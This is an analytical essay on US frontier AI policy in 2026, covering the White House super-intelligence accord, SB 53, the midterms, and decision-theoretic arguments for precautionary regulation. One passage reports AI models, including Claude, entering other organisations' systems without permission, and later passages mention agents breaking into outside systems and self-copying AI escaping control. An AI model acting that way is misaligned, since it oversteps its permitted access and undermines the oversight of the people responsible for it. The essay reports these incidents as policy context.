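The administration went no further that summer. In July Sriram Krishnan, its outgoing adviser on AI, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Officials drafted an order for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that would oversee the developers of the most advanced models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled.

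### The September accord

By September, incidents involving AI agents had given the government another reason to act. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence".

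The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways. They also promised to have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed. The companies already did some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

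Trump's own view of regulation seems to have changed little. Two weeks before the signing, he called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", according to Basu. On the day of the signing, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, however, said AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

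On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have held a meeting of its board committee.

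These dates make it easier to check whether the companies are keeping their promises, but they also illustrate the objection to Barnett. The minimum standards will arrive almost ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In April Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media that he expected Anthropic's models to double in power every four months. At that rate, its models in January would be more than five times as powerful as Mythos. "Power" has no agreed unit, so the figure is only illustrative, but voluntary standards are likely to lag well behind the models that prompted them.

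### How the accord differs from a law

California's SB 53 is a useful comparison, because it covers many of the same companies and is already in force.

| | White House accord | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The six companies that signed | Every developer above the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue |
| What a company must disclose | Nothing to the public; auditors and internal teams report to a board committee | A safety framework to the public, and critical incidents to the state |
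| Who checks | An internal team and an outside auditor | State officials, with no compulsory outside audit |
| Penalty | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| After a change of government | Lasts as long as the companies keep to it | Lasts unless California repeals it or federal law overrides it |

The accord looks stronger than SB 53 on verification, since SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. However, NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the signatories did not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The auditor also has to assess only whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass.

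Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common method of testing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill this gap. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. This gives companies their own reason to want a law, because following the government's standards would be less legally risky than agreeing on standards with their competitors.

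A new president wouldn't need to repeal the accord. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and his successor could ignore them. The compulsory reports in Biden's executive order were no more durable, because a later president can revoke an executive order. A state law is harder to remove, though a broad federal preemption law could override it.

### Preparing for a law or replacing one

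The signatories themselves wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden similarly thought the June order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

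There are good reasons to expect voluntary audits to lead to compulsory ones. A company that has already hired an auditor loses little if a law later requires one, so it has less reason to oppose the law. Lawmakers can also see which audits found problems and write their rules accordingly. Similarly, frontier developers began publishing safety policies voluntarily before California required large developers to publish them. Sacks opposed voluntary reviews because he evidently thought they could lead to compulsory ones.

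Voluntary commitments can also make a law seem unnecessary. Trump used the accord this way when he told reporters that companies "understand that they have to self-police". *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) had argued in May that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that companies shouldn't help design their own reviews. Britain is also a warning, since it still hasn't made companies' 2023 commitments binding.

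After Trump called off the May signing, the lawyer Andrew Lee wrote in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (2026) that the industry's objections had stopped even a voluntary framework with no penalties. A binding law would presumably meet stronger objections. But Trump signed a version of the order four days after Lee's article appeared, so the companies that objected got a shorter review rather than no review.

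Whether voluntary steps lead to a law seems to depend mostly on whether lawmakers already want one. California's legislature wanted a law and could build on what companies were already doing. Trump doesn't want one, and the accord gives him something to offer people who are worried about AI. The accord may still help supporters of the FRONTIER Act, which contains duties similar to several of the accord's promises, because companies will find it harder to tell Congress that they can't do what they have promised to do.

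### What voters seem to want

Barnett expected governments to respond to growing public fear of AI, and there is evidence of that fear. In April, GZERO Media reported that only a minority of American voters viewed AI positively. A growing number feared losing their jobs to it, and voters were blaming data centres for higher energy costs. McGuire predicted that opposing all AI regulation would soon be "politically untenable".

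In the November midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 Senate majority. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Sacks had backed a campaign operation of more than $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. The operation did not prevent these results, though Republicans might have done worse without it.

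The election is weak evidence that voters want frontier safety laws. The exit poll result combines AI with data centres, so it groups voters angry about electricity bills with those who fear an engineered virus. Cheaper power might satisfy the first group, and Trump said in September that companies had agreed to help reduce energy costs and support local schools. The result also doesn't show which policy voters wanted, although the earlier polls suggest that few wanted faster development. Voters had other reasons to be unhappy with Trump, including inflation and the war with Iran, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

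The election suggests that a politician can now support AI rules without much fear of losing votes. That makes a federal law more likely, but Trump can veto one until he leaves office in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills need the support of 60 senators just to reach a final vote in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have.

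Some Republicans may be willing to support AI safety legislation. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is one of three chairs of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. But Lori Trahan may go ahead with a stricter FRONTIER Act without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, which would probably make Republican votes harder to win. Democrats also haven't agreed on how to organise their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

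The new majority can investigate without Trump's consent. Democrats have indicated they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and committees can demand documents and testimony. This could reveal information that the accord lets companies keep private, though a hearing can't require a company to change its safeguards.

AI safety could also become a partisan issue. Basu reports a fear inside AI companies that people will treat warnings about catastrophe as opposition to Trump. Federal policy might then change with each election instead of getting steadily stricter as Barnett expected.

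States may act before Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and a law in any of these states could bind the companies that signed the accord. Congress could still override such a law, but the broad preemption that Trump wants is now unlikely to pass before the next election.

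## Whether too little regulation is the worse mistake

State legislators who no longer expect Congress to override them may still hesitate, because a safety law could do more harm than good. Supporters of precautionary regulation can answer this worry with an argument that has three premises:

1. Under-regulation risks a far larger loss than over-regulation does.
2. Lawmakers can undo excessive rules, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.
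3. The realistic alternative to an imperfect safety law is no safety law.

If all three premises are true, a lawmaker who is unsure about a safety law should lean towards passing it. The first matters most, because if a bad rule could do as much harm as the catastrophe it targets, lawmakers would have good reason to wait even when nobody was offering a better bill.

### Why governments hold back

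In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, writes that most governments are "more wary of overregulating than underregulating AI". He blames this partly on fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere. He also thinks governments have lost power to companies, which released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford tracked in 2022. International institutions, in his view, are bad at solving problems that need every country to act. As a result, those most able to restrain AI have the least interest in doing so. He repeated the point about innovation in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), making an exception only for the European Union.

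As an example of research moving abroad, Chesterman writes in *When to Regulate AI* that American researchers fell behind foreign ones after the United States limited stem cell research in 2001. He considers it rational for a small country to hold back on regulating AI, since it will mostly have to follow rules that larger markets set. If such a country banned a kind of AI research, it would lose the research and make the rest of the world hardly any safer.

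Governments also face a dilemma about when to regulate, which David Collingridge set out in 1980 and Chesterman describes in *From Ethics to Law* (2023). When a technology is new, a government could control it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become slow and expensive. In 1906, for example, a British royal commission on cars thought their main danger was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and countries struggle to reduce them. The example gives some support to both sides, because early rules would have targeted the wrong harm, but waiting let economies become dependent on cars.

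Chesterman accepts that a government may have good reasons to wait, such as to avoid distorting a young market. He calls this "masterly inactivity", a phrase from nineteenth-century British policy on Afghanistan, and warns that it is useful only if the government uses the time to prepare. In May 2023, almost three years before Anthropic announced Mythos, he thought general AI was far enough away that stopping development well short of it would be excessive. That view would be harder to defend today.

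His account explains why governments hold back, but it doesn't show that holding back is a mistake. A country can be right to fear losing business even if the same fear leads countries as a group to regulate too little. Governments also differ in which mistake they make. According to an essay from Chicago Booth, a business school, the United States regulates "too little, too late" and Europe "too much, too soon".

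### A rule for deciding

Whether a particular safety rule is worth having depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the danger is real;
- *r*, the share of the loss that the rule would prevent;
- *L*, the size of the loss if the danger is real and nobody regulates;
- *C*, the cost of the rule, including any benefits it delays or prevents.

Without the rule, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With the rule, it falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but society also loses *C* whether or not the danger is real. The rule is therefore worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must exceed a threshold of *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

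Suppose the loss would be 100 times the cost of the rule, and the rule would prevent a fifth of it. If the danger is real, the rule saves 20 at a cost of 1, so it is worth having if *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. If the loss is only 10 times the cost, the rule saves 2 and the threshold rises to 50%. The table adds two more cases.

| Case | *r* | *L* | *C* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large loss | 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 5% |
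| Smaller loss | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Less effective rule | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| More expensive rule | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 50% |

Overestimating *L* tenfold distorts the decision exactly as much as overestimating *r* tenfold. The first premise is therefore not enough on its own, because it compares only *L* with *C*. If a catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as a rule, but the rule would prevent only 0.5% of the loss, the rule would save half of what it costs and would not be worth having, even if the danger were certain.

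Supporters of precaution usually emphasise *L*, since a large enough loss can justify a rule even when *p* is small. Their opponents dispute the other three quantities. Thierer wants regulators to demonstrate the danger before they regulate, which requires evidence about *p*. Chesterman's stem cell example is a reason to think *r* is low, because a rule prevents little harm if the dangerous work moves abroad.

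Others think *C* could be enormous. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* calls the loss from stifling AI "incalculable", because people could miss out on self-driving cars, medical tools and better defences against hacking. If that is right, the first premise is false for some rules. But a rule would have to be very strict to stifle AI. Scott Alexander estimated that complying with laws like SB 53 would cost 1% or 2% as much as training a frontier model, and even ten times that would not deprive anyone of self-driving cars.

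A less burdensome rule probably prevents less harm too. A duty to publish a safety plan has a low *C* and perhaps a low *r*, while a strict licence may have a high *C* and a high *r*. Supporters can make regulation look better than it is by combining the *r* of a licence with the *C* of a published plan, and opponents can make it look worse by doing the reverse.

The decision rule also simplifies the problem by putting lives, money and lost inventions on one scale and assuming that lawmakers choose only once, with no chance to learn more. If a regulation is likely to stay in force after it stops being useful, *C* has to include the losses it causes from then on.

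### Planning for the worst case

Nobody can measure how likely the worst AI dangers are. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that lawmakers should act anyway. He imagines government scientists who warn that a new technology could do enormous harm to the population but can't say how likely that is. He thinks only a radical libertarian would want the government to wait for a precise figure. Governments already act on rough estimates when they deal with climate change, pandemics and genetic modification.

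When a technology carries more than a trivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. In the first case in the table, maximin favours the rule because the worst outcome is a loss of 100 without it and 81 with it (the 80 that the rule fails to prevent plus its cost of 1).

Maximin doesn't take the probability into account. It gives the same answer as the decision rule would if the danger were certain, so it would approve a rule that gives up 19 to guard against a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100. Tokson avoids that result by using maximin only for risks that are more than trivial. But lawmakers then need at least a rough estimate of *p* to judge whether it is trivial. He also accepts that regulation could be wrong if policymakers think the lost benefits of AI probably outweigh the harms. That is sensible, but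 it relies on ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than maximin.

Maximin also gives less guidance if both choices could end in disaster. If a rule slowed down AI that would have produced a vaccine during a deadly pandemic, the worst outcome with the rule might be as bad as the worst outcome without it.

Tokson has two reasons for thinking the risk is more than trivial. One is a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the probability of human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. The other is that forecasters can break the risk into parts, estimating how likely it is that someone builds AI more capable than people, that this AI pursues goals people don't want, and that people then die out. Each part has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess and Go, one system meant to sort data learned to delete it instead, and other species have died out 100 to 1,000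 times faster since humans came to dominate the planet.

Multiplying the estimates for each part gives an estimate for the whole. Estimates of 50%, 20% and 10%, for example, give 1%. Breaking the problem up makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high, the result could be 27 times too high.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough

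Tokson was responding to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who argue the opposite in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that AI might be very dangerous, but they object to governments restricting people based on a probability estimate that nobody can justify.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" considers three ways to justify an estimate of existential risk from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no earlier cases of superhuman AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. The remaining method is personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed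 up as numbers".

The judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) spent months trying to persuade each other. The table shows how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ended at | Median | Upper quarter began at |
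|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Of these figures, only 12% is above the 5% threshold from the first example. But extinction would surely be worse than 100 times the cost of a modest safety rule. If *L* is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and every figure in the table is above it except the one close to zero. This still assumes that the rule prevents a fifth of the loss, which is optimistic for a modest rule. Whether to regulate therefore depends on how much people think is at stake, as well as on the forecasts.

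A good record in other forecasts doesn't show who is right about AI's risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally accurate except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI's risks are too high, because people who find AI frightening are more likely to study those risks.

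Narayanan and Kapoor's main principle is that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts people should be able to give them reasons they couldn't reasonably reject, especially when the burdens fall unevenly. Their example is limits on releasing models openly, which would burden companies and users who benefit from free models. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, since reasonable people disagree about the reasons for many rules. He has a point, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to apply the principle so strictly. They can say that a rule should have better evidence behind it when it burdens people more.

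On that reading, their argument is strong against a halt to AI development but weak against a duty to report test results. They themselves favour policies that do some good even if AI risk is negligible. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that building up governments' ability to regulate makes sense whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less persuasive when they add that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. As a reader commented under the essay, uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. A government that decides not to regulate is also acting on a guess, namely that *p* is below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict freedom, but this view about liberty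 gives no reason to think AI is safe.

Their criticism also applies mainly to extinction, and most frontier safety laws would help against smaller disasters. The evidence about those is better, since Anthropic has shown what Mythos can do to software, and AI agents have already broken into outside systems. But the loss would be smaller, so supporters of these laws need a higher *p* than they would for extinction.

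### Precaution has dangers of its own

Cass Sunstein's objection, that precaution seems to forbid both a technology and its regulation, is about *C*. Rules can kill people as well as protect them. Chesterman reports that Sunstein's 2005 book on precaution explains why democracies overlook this. People give losses more weight than gains, and public opinion reacts strongly to whichever danger is in the news.

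Delayed medicines are the usual example of the harm over-regulation can do. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was slow to approve misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, in the early 1980s. It estimates that the delay led to up to 15,000 deaths. Families complain when an approved drug harms identifiable people, but most of those who die because a good drug was delayed never learn that it could have saved them.

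The article makes a similar argument about driverless cars, which could reduce road deaths by up to 90%. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016. The article cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, in which a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 additional deaths and one of 25% to 112,400. These figures depend on driverless cars being much safer than human drivers. If the cars are that safe, the deaths belong in *C*, and a regulator who leaves them out will approve rules that do more harm than good.

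Drug regulators, however, seem to have the opposite bias from the governments Chesterman describes. The FDA has to approve each drug, so people blame it when an approved drug hurts someone, but no American agency has to approve AI models. Politicians are also more likely to hear from companies that might move their investments than from the victims of a future AI disaster, who can't complain yet. Misoprostol shows that regulators neglect harms whose victims they can't see, and for AI those may well be the harms of under-regulation.

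The comparison also fits a licence better than a duty to publish a safety plan, because a licence could delay a useful model just as the FDA delayed misoprostol. The magazine article generally opposes precaution but accepts that existential threats may need stricter control.

### Limiting precaution to ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and four co-authors try to answer critics like Sunstein by restricting precaution to a few extreme cases. They would place the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action, but only if the action could cause ruin, which they define as irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. For local or recoverable harms, they recommend weighing costs and benefits as usual.

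One of their reasons is that small risks add up. A gambler who keeps taking a small chance of losing everything will eventually lose everything. Taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable once, but taking it 10,000 times gives about a 63% chance of ruin (1 − 0.9999^10,000). If each new generation of AI models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 generations would be about 18%.

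This calculation assumes that the risk is the same for each generation. If developers learn from each generation how to make the next one safer, the total may stay small. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total stays below 2% however many generations follow. The total depends on whether safety improves faster than the models become more dangerous.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss, because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite, so no finite benefit could justify the risk. In the decision rule, the threshold for *p* would fall to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. But the same reasoning counts against regulation if there is some tiny chance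 that slowing AI down would leave humanity defenceless against a plague or an asteroid. Both choices then risk an infinite loss, and the calculation can't favour either.

To avoid this, the co-authors require a credible way for the harm to spread worldwide. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because engineers have studied its dangers closely and an accident does mostly local damage. They include genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread uncontrollably. But by 2014 nearly 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified, and global ruin has not followed. The co-authors would reply that surviving so far proves little, since evidence of ruin always comes too late. That is true, but it also makes it hard to see what evidence could ever show that they were wrong to include a technology.

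They don't discuss AI, but their test separates some of its dangers fairly well. A biased hiring tool does local harm that a company can correct. An engineered virus, or an AI system that copies itself beyond human control, could spread worldwide. Chesterman makes a similar distinction for a different reason. He thinks the precautionary principle should apply to AI turning on its creators but not to driverless cars, because people already understand car crashes and can compare the risk with that of human drivers.

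### What economic models add

The decision rule treats regulation as lawmakers' one-time choice. Economists have studied what happens when society can wait and learn about a technology before using it more widely.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new one improves faster but might turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. A school system, for instance, might find that AI harms learning but be unable to stop students from using it.

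In their model, every year without a disaster is mildly good news. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years with no disaster, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 4%. A sector should switch when its yearly gain from the new technology is greater than the product of:

- the current probability that the technology is harmful;
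- the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes a disaster;
- the chance that the sector can't switch back;
- the total future loss if it can't.

If the chance of getting stuck is 50%, the yearly gain must at first exceed 0.5% of that future loss (10% × 10% × 50%). Ten years later, it need only exceed about 0.2%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with sectors where a disaster would do little damage.

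Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful, so faster progress raises the possible loss. A short delay also sacrifices less when progress is faster, because most of the benefits come later anyway. The finding holds only if the damage would be large, and very early on faster progress can instead justify faster adoption. Even so, it directly challenges the view that AI's rapid improvement is itself a reason to remove rules.

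Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If it can't do that, it can still help by banning the technology in the riskiest sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

The conclusions depend most on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If Thierer is right that people learn by trying things, they learn much less by waiting than the model implies. The model also leaves out rival countries that might adopt the technology first. And because it is about where people use a technology, it supports rules on particular uses of AI more directly than rules on training frontier models.

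In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study a company that learns about a technology as it develops it, and a regulator who can't tell what the company has learned or even how it learns. The main danger is what they call weak optimism, in which the company has seen no disaster so far and stays just confident enough to continue, even though the regulator would stop if it had the same information. A tax that rises steadily with development may not prevent this, but a fixed limit on development does.

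*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) extends this to cover learning by waiting as well as learning by doing. It recommends a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator raises or lowers as it learns more. For example, a regulator might allow the computing power of the largest training runs to at most triple each year, and relax the limit if tests go well.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is keener than society to push ahead, since it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. The cap stops the company from going too fast. If the company chooses to go more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society, being more cautious, would want to slow down too. A poorly informed regulator therefore does at least as well with the cap as if it had controlled the technology itself using only what it knew.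 No other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case.

The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a policy that meets it can be needlessly slow in ordinary cases. It also comes from a model with one company and no foreign rivals, in which the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how strict the cap should be or who should set it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training more powerful models looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a lot without causing significant harm. Someone can therefore accept their argument for speed limits and still think today's limit should be high.

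None of these models shows how much a delay would improve safety, which is a large part of *r*. The economist Li Gan takes up this question in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), asking whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe near 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year so that rivals don't catch up.

In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Without new safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator can allow 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety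 research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the danger within the limit without delaying the developer by more than a year.

In one plan he studies, the developer works on safety first and then follows its original path about a year late. By then it has much more computing power, so it can keep to the original pace and use the remaining power for safety. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. In the decision rule, *r* would be about 0.9.

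But the 75% and the productivity of safety research come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to both. The productivity figure also affects both sides of the decision rule. If safety research works less well than Gan assumes, a year's delay prevents less harm, but keeping the danger below the same limit could take years longer, and customers could lose far more.

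## Whether excessive rules can be undone

The second premise of the case for precaution is that lawmakers can undo an excessive rule but not a catastrophe. If so, a mistaken safety law causes a few years of unnecessary work, and lawmakers who are unsure about a law can pass it now and correct it later. But if rules usually stay in force long after they stop being useful, a mistaken law could cause many times more unnecessary work.

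### The value of keeping options open

The premise has a basis in environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines what to do with wild land when nobody yet knows its value and development would permanently destroy it.

Suppose developing a valley is worth 10. Leaving it wild is worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability, and people will know which in a year. A government that had to make a permanent decision today would develop the valley, because 10 is more than the average of 9. But a government that waits can develop the valley if leaving it wild turns out to be worth 0, and leave it wild if that turns out to be worth 18. It would then get either 10 or 18, an average of 14, so it should wait unless a year's delay loses more than 4.

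The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Developing a valley immediately has no such value, because a government that later regrets it can't restore the land.

If the danger turns out to be imaginary, lawmakers can repeal a safety rule and developers can carry on. Without a rule, lawmakers might learn that the danger is real only after a model has helped someone release an engineered virus, when it is too late to prevent the harm. A lawmaker might therefore support a rule for a year or two, even if they think it is slightly worse than no rule on today's evidence.

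This reasoning depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Acemoglu and Lensman's model makes a similar assumption, which is doubtful if people learn about AI by building it. This doubt is a good objection to a pause, but it hardly applies to a duty to report test results, which gives lawmakers more information.

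The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, and gives the example of fishing fleets, since boats are hard to convert to other uses. A company can dismiss its compliance staff when a rule ends, but if a rule delays a drug that AI would have found, the deaths in the meantime are permanent. Lawmakers then have to compare two permanent losses, and the case for regulating again depends on the first premise.

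Regulators may also have an option between blocking a technology and leaving it alone. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking an innovation with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If neither is much larger than the other, the best policy is to wait and monitor. One way to do this is a regulatory sandbox, a small supervised trial. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are a poor fit for general-purpose AI models, because these models have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the loss from a wrong decision. Duties to test and report may be a better way to monitor them.

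### The cost of a rule that stays

The decision rule for regulation included the cost of a regulation only once. Suppose instead that a regulation costs 1 unit for every year it is in force. With probability *q* it lasts 20 years, and otherwise lawmakers repeal it after one year. Its expected cost is 20*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 19*q*.

As in the first example, the rule would prevent a loss of 20 if the danger is real, so the probability of danger must exceed (1 + 19*q*) ÷ 20.

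| Chance that the rule lasts 20 years (*q*) | Expected cost | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 14.5% |
| 25% | 5.75 | 28.75% |
| 50% | 10.5 | 52.5% |
| 100% | 20 | 100% |

If the rule has an even chance of lasting, a lawmaker should support it only if the danger is more likely than not. A 5% risk was enough to justify the same rule when it lasted a year, but it is far too small here.

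But this calculation counts up to 20 years of the rule's costs and only one year of its benefits. If each year's models bring a new danger and the rule prevents a loss of 20 every year, the benefits last as long as the costs, and the threshold is 5% for any value of *q*. Persistence raises the threshold only when a rule's costs last longer than its benefits.

The yearly cost of a rule may also fall as companies get used to it. If the cost halves every year, a rule that lasts 20 years costs about 2 in total. With *q* at 50%, the expected cost is 1.5 and the threshold is 7.5%. The second premise therefore depends on how often rules stay in force after they stop being useful and on whether they get cheaper to follow.

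### Environmental review and nuclear power

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that people who worry about AI should not expect governments to make it safer. He thinks governments respond to short-term pressures and well-organised groups, so a well-intentioned law can end up doing a lot of harm.

One of his examples is environmental review in the United States. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Opponents can sue if they think a study is incomplete, which gives agencies a reason to write very long ones. As a result, a law for protecting the environment can delay a wind farm. Congress did not add page limits and deadlines to the law until the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023.

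That is strong evidence that a rule can keep its faults for decades. But environmental review causes delay because a project can't go ahead until the study is finished, and because outsiders can challenge the study in court. The state frontier laws mostly lack these features, though a licence for AI models could easily have both.

Nuclear power has a similar history. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations (Executive Order 14300). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. In POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the NRC's chairman calls the rewrite the most comprehensive redesign of the system "in nearly 50 years".

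People disagree about how much of the rise in American reactor costs is due to regulation. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the free-market think tank AEI, gives most weight to safety requirements that the government imposed on plants already under construction. It cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of reactors that were being built at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Their median cost, excluding interest, was 2.8 times that of plants finished before the accident, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. In The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying that regulation matters because they dislike the obvious remedy.

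Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 50 years of American construction data in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* and found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, although experience should have made them cheaper. According to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, changes in safety rules could account for only some of the extra cost.

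The Institute for Progress attributes most of the increase in the 1970s and 1980s to labour. From 1976 to 1988 labour costs rose by 18.7% a year and material costs by 7.7%, while general inflation was 5.5%. More than half of the labour cost went to professionals such as engineers, supervisors and quality inspectors. Both new safety rules and bad management create work for these people, so the figures don't settle the dispute.

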